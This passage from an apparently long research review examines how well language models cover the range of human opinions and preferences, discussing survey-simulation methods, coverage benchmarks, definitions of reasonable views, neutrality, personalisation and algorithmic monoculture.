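The paper scores the result by its Jensen–Shannon distance from real survey answers, which is zero for a perfect match. On GlobalOpinionQA and a subset of health and environment questions, the distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than for Modular Pluralism, a system that combines models trained on text from different communities. The researchers also used data on individual survey respondents to check the estimates for particular groups. Generating several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average error for these groups by 29.9 percent, from 0.381 to 0.267.

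Averaging many estimates tends to spread out the result, which can reduce the error even if the perspectives are unrealistic. *Demographic Pluralism* does not include an even split between the options as a baseline, which would have been a useful check. But spreading does not seem to be the whole explanation. When most people agreed on an answer, the method's estimates were about as concentrated as those of the other systems. Removing the demographic groups while keeping several perspectives also usually made the match worse.

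The group estimates are still far from perfect. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which should not happen if both the estimates and the weights are accurate. Errors were larger for groups with greater weight. The weights are also approximate, because the method multiplies the share of people with each characteristic as though the characteristics were unrelated. If 20 percent of a population is over 65 and 30 percent has a degree, the method assumes that 6 percent is over 65 and has a degree, even where few older people went to university.

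The researchers warn that the personas may contain stereotypes and that the plausibility filter may remove real minorities. If the filter rejected elderly women with university degrees as implausible in a particular country, for instance, the method would never generate their views. The researchers therefore advise against using the estimates in place of surveys or consultation with the people concerned. More perspectives per group can make a simulated population more realistic overall, but checking whether a model represents a particular view fairly requires asking people who hold it.

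The same uncertainty affects negatively correlated sampling. Some of the additional traditional answers may be caricatures that a model judge accepts but a traditional person would not. Community Alignment could help test this, because its first turns offered people the default response alongside the more varied ones. A researcher could ask some religious annotators to label the answers that reflect their values, then check how often other religious annotators chose those answers over the default.

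### Preferences that the scale did not register

The scales that researchers use leave out some preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to imagine telling an AI model how it should always behave. The answers averaged 40 words. A researcher coded each answer for a list of values, recording whether the participant wanted the value, wanted its opposite or had mixed feelings. A second person coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them.

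Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested, and 49 percent did so. The other half may also care about it, since the same participants had rated factuality as very important in Kirk and colleagues' survey. People answer an open question with what they think of first, so a value that few of them mention may still be one that many would rate as important if asked about it.

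The participants' answers also show that people can mean different things by "truthful". Among those who wanted truthful answers, some asked for claims with sources, some for the opinions of experts and some for unpopular views. Suppose three parents ask whether a vegan diet is safe for a toddler. One wants links to studies, one wants to know what paediatricians recommend, and one wants the arguments that official advice leaves out. All three would rate truthfulness highly, but an answer written for one could disappoint the other two. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions would not capture this difference, since all three answers could be equally secular-rational.

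Participants also disagreed about whether a model should behave like a human and whether it should have strict safeguards. None of the four dimensions in the five-country survey measures either disagreement. A model could match everyone's position on those dimensions and still put off people who dislike a chatbot that claims to have feelings.

The percentages are approximate because deciding which value a sentence expresses is partly subjective. Agreement between the two human coders was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The list of values also leaves out practical wishes, such as shorter answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first tried using a language model to build the list as it read the answers, but its categories became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. Finding preferences that a scale has missed still seems to require people to read what others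 write.

More varied sampling cannot reliably fill this kind of gap, because nobody has yet defined what should vary. Researchers first have to let people describe what they want, as Zhang and colleagues did in their exploratory study, and then offer answers that differ in that respect. If a new group chooses consistently among those answers, the preference belongs in the next measure of coverage.

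Some of the preferences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found are conditional. Participants often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A person might want plain, impersonal answers most of the time but a warm, human-sounding one when she asks for comfort. A single choice between two answers cannot record this distinction. A study of default responses could also count the missing warm answer as a gap in coverage, even if the model would give one only on request, as she wants.

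## Whether the uncovered part should be covered

A gap in coverage is a defect only if models ought to fill it. The usual argument is that if some people hold a reasonable view, or want a reasonable kind of answer, and are worse off when models leave it out, then models should offer it. This is plausible for a religious reply to a grieving user, since many people would want one, no evidence rules it out, and a secular reply may comfort them less. For other gaps, each step of the argument is open to doubt.

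### Whether people want the missing answers

Some estimates count a human answer as uncovered when no model wrote anything like it. But people may not prefer the kind of answer that people write. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found evidence of this using the morals of stories. They took summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and machine-translated each one into the other 13 languages. Three people wrote a short moral for each of the 196 texts, and several models did the same.

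The morals GPT-4o wrote for stories varied less between languages than the morals people wrote. For one story, its morals included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Yet when Wu and Piper collected over 2,100 reader choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, even when the human author shared the reader's language and country.

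Both results make sense if people's answers are scattered around a central one. Let σ² be the average squared distance between a person's answer and the centre. If people write independently, the average squared distance between two people's answers is 2σ². A model that always gives the central answer is therefore closer to people, on average, than they are to one another, even though its answers never vary. Similarly, in the study, morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled a person's moral more than two people's morals in the same language resembled each other.

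However, readers compared the model's moral with another person's, so the study does not show that they would have preferred it to one of their own. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12 percent of the human morals for looking too much like a model's work, which could have removed some of the better-written ones. Readers slightly favoured human morals from their own culture over those from elsewhere.

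The study gives good reason not to treat every unmatched human text as a loss to users. It is a weaker objection to OvertonBench, because people there rated the models' own answers.

### What makes a view reasonable

Few people think that models should offer every view that anyone holds, so which views they should offer depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or wide support.

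Suppose 30 percent of adults in some country believe that antibiotics cure colds. Colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't work on, so the evidence against the belief is conclusive. But 30 percent is a significant part of the population, so the belief would count as reasonable, and a model with full coverage would have to present it.

Sorensen and colleagues could reply that they meant questions with no established correct answer. They define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. That definition would exclude the question about antibiotics. But under it, a false belief held by 95 percent of people would count as correct, which is worse. The simplest fix is to let popularity count only where the evidence leaves a question open. Someone would still have to judge when the evidence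 is conclusive, and people who hold a false belief often dispute that too.

OvertonBench largely avoids this problem because Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that people cannot settle by recalling facts. Its scores therefore help little in deciding how models should treat widely held false beliefs.

The definition also leaves unclear whether a good argument counts as evidence, which matters for rare views. Suppose one adult in 500 thinks a country should choose its legislators by lottery, and a few political theorists have defended the idea carefully. The view is too rare to qualify through popularity, and it could qualify through evidence only if a good argument counts.

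How researchers apply the definition may matter more than its wording. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could survey a population, group the answers and drop those with too little support. A survey of 60 people, about as many as judged each question in OvertonBench, would have only an 11 percent chance of including anyone who favours the lottery. Alternatively, researchers could list the unreasonable answers and check whether a model gives any of them. A model could then mention the lottery without penalty unless somebody had put it on the list, so the burden of proof would fall on the lottery's critics rather than its supporters.

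The idea of reasonable pluralism comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A coverage score needs a definite set of views as its denominator, so it can't leave the term vague. Choosing that set by popularity ties it to the opinions of the time. In 1850, for example, a popularity threshold would probably have excluded support for women's suffrage in most countries.

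### Whether users are worse off

Models can often write the missing answer on request. A religious believer, for example, can ask for a religious reply in a few words. But the people whose preferences are furthest from the default have to ask most often. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that minority communities may have to do more of the work of adapting a model to their needs.

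Users also can't ask for a view they have never heard of. Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of an answer about climate policy that stresses economic efficiency and omits arguments about justice. Someone new to the subject would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

A harder objection is that many users don't want a range of views. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce what they already believe, so a model that covered more views might please its users less. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, so a user could benefit from an answer she likes less. This reply is reasonable for a voter comparing policies, but not for someone who wants comfort or an idea for dinner. But if coverage is good for people whether or not they want it, surveys of their preferences cannot show how much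 coverage models should provide.

### Accuracy, brevity and harm

Even if users would benefit from a missing view, including it has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues compare several ways for a model to approximate political neutrality. They rate presenting all reasonable views as good for usefulness, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, but poor for safety and clarity.

One drawback of covering more viewpoints is that answers get longer. OvertonBench found about eight viewpoints per question on average. Giving each one 50 words would take 400 words, while keeping the whole answer within PRISM's 50-word limit would leave about six words for each. Fisher and colleagues warn that long answers can overload readers and may contain irrelevant material added only to increase coverage.

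Covering more views can also reduce accuracy, since placing a weak view beside a strong one may suggest that they are equally credible. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the support or certainty behind each view, though they acknowledge that the models of 2024 struggled to do this. Public support for a view can also be high when its certainty is low, so a model that reported only public support for the claim about antibiotics would make that claim look stronger than it is.

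Some views can hurt particular users. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might ask whether she should skip lunch. Fasting has many supporters and some evidence behind it, but presenting the case for it to her could be dangerous. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to impose restrictions for reasons such as safety. A low coverage score could then result from a justified decision, so readers would need to know which omissions the developer intended. Developers could also abuse this exception by calling a merely inconvenient view unsafe.

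Zhang and colleagues see the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step. They do not recommend that developers steer models to "any and all preferences as the end goal", and they do not advocate deploying models optimised for a single value, such as traditional values. This position is easier to defend than the argument for filling every gap, because a developer who offers annotators a religious reply learns how many of them want one and can still decide later when a model should give it.

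### Limits on personalisation

Giving each user only the view she wants would avoid the 400-word answer. Kirk and colleagues call this *personalised alignment*. The probability of each word wₜ then depends on the user Uᵢ as well as on the preceding words:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

With personalisation, a religious user could get a religious reply to her grief without asking for it, and nobody else would have to read it. Personalisation could also prevent some unwarranted assumptions. One of the paper's examples is WebGPT, an earlier system that gave priority to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

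The risks come from the same ability to adapt. A model might wrongly infer a user's religion from where she lives, or keep confirming what she already believes. Kirk and colleagues fear that if this happened to many people, society would become more polarised. A user might get exactly the answers she prefers and understand other people less well as a result.

They therefore propose limits at three levels. The law would forbid some content, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wanted. Within the law, each developer would set its own rules, so one might permit a model with far-left or far-right values while another allowed only centrist ones. Users could adjust whatever remained, such as the style and reading level of the answers. No rule could override one at a higher level.

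This arrangement leaves most of the hard political cases to companies, without guidance on how to decide them. But few of the missing answers in the five-country survey are hard cases. A prayer for a bereaved user or cautious advice about saving money threatens nobody else, so the need for limits is a poor reason to withhold either. A company could still wait for users to say they want the prayer rather than guess who does.

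### Coverage and neutrality

On political questions, a developer may care more about appearing neutral than about covering every view, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose four of the six viewpoints on gun control favour stricter laws to some degree. An answer that gave every viewpoint equal space would spend two-thirds of its length on that side, and a reader on the other side could fairly call it slanted. Giving each side half the answer would address that complaint, but each of the four viewpoints would then get half as much space as each of the other two.

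It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The evidence from OvertonBench is the correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality, across seven models and 15 questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, but the rank correlation they report (a Kendall's τ of −0.24) implies many exceptions. If there were no ties, the model with higher coverage seemed more slanted in 13 of the 21 pairs of models and more neutral in the other eight.

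With seven models, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.89 to 0.50. The data are compatible with a strong conflict between coverage and neutrality, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for the two to go together. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one about 36 percent of the time. Both calculations treat the models as independent, although two came from OpenAI and two from Meta.

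Even if the conflict is real, coverage should not necessarily give way. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, since a moderate position is still a position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. A model that refuses to answer may treat all sides alike, but it doesn't help the user. If complete neutrality is impossible, a developer has to choose between imperfect approximations of it, and covering the main views is one of them.

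### Whether sameness is a problem in itself

Low coverage is also worrying because so many models give the same kind of answer. Strictly, *algorithmic monoculture* means that every decision of some type depends on one algorithm. Zhang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for different models that produce the same outcomes.

Much of the debate concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen résumés, so an applicant the software misjudged could be rejected by one employer after another. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. In one of their examples, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate gets neither job under two of the six possible rankings. If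 each firm has its own, she gets neither job under 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, her chance of getting neither job is one-third in both cases.

This defence depends on a fixed number of places, but chatbot replies have no such limit. If 40 of 100 users want a religious reply and every model gives a secular one, all 40 go without and nobody else benefits in their place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sameness can exclude more people in such settings. They give the example of film awards, where a shared ranking would give every best actor prize to the same person. They expect competition to limit this, since viewers would lose interest in ceremonies with identical results. A chatbot company could similarly try to win over religious users. But the 21 models in the five-country survey came from competing companies and still leaned the same way in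 English, so competition had apparently done little by early 2025.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a group can make worse decisions overall when its members share an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. One answer is to combine several algorithms into one. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many estimates chose the best candidates. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst.

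The remedy works in these simulations because every candidate has a true quality that each algorithm estimates with some error, and averaging the estimates cancels much of that error. A reply to a grieving user has no single true quality to estimate. If a believer rates a prayer highly and an atheist rates it low, neither is mistaken, and the average matches neither person's view. Combining estimates is therefore a good argument for sameness on factual questions but a poor one where people want different things.

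Perhaps the most compelling objection to sameness, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it discourages exploration. Suppose people keep choosing between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people stop trying it and never discover their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, this failure is more likely when everyone shares the same information than when several groups learn separately and an observer pools their results at the end.

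Preference datasets without religious replies have a similar weakness, but fixing it does not require different developers to build different models. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms already experiment with options that look worse, and that small differences between users can produce enough exploration. Showing annotators deliberately varied answers would serve the same purpose for a chatbot developer.

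Hiring is a less useful comparison for people whose main fear is that public discussion will narrow. *Steering Responsible AI* (2023) warns of growing reliance on a few dominant intermediaries in political and cultural life, but accepts that algorithms have limited influence on individual preferences. Suppose a person consults five sources, each with a 30 percent chance of omitting some view. If the omissions are independent, she has about a 0.2 percent chance of missing the view. If all five sources share the same default, her chance is 30 percent, even though no single source is worse.

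How much an omitted view matters depends on what else people read and whether the omission changes what they think. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions, so an effect is plausible. But leaving out a view is different from arguing against it, and an effect on individual users does not establish an effect on public debate. Researchers could test for an effect directly by giving groups of people models with higher or lower coverage for several months, then comparing how many positions each group could describe fairly.

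The worry that models narrow the range of views people hear is also a reason to care how models increase their coverage. Personalised replies could cover every user's preferred view while showing each user only that view. Public discussion would benefit more if each answer included some views the user did not already hold.
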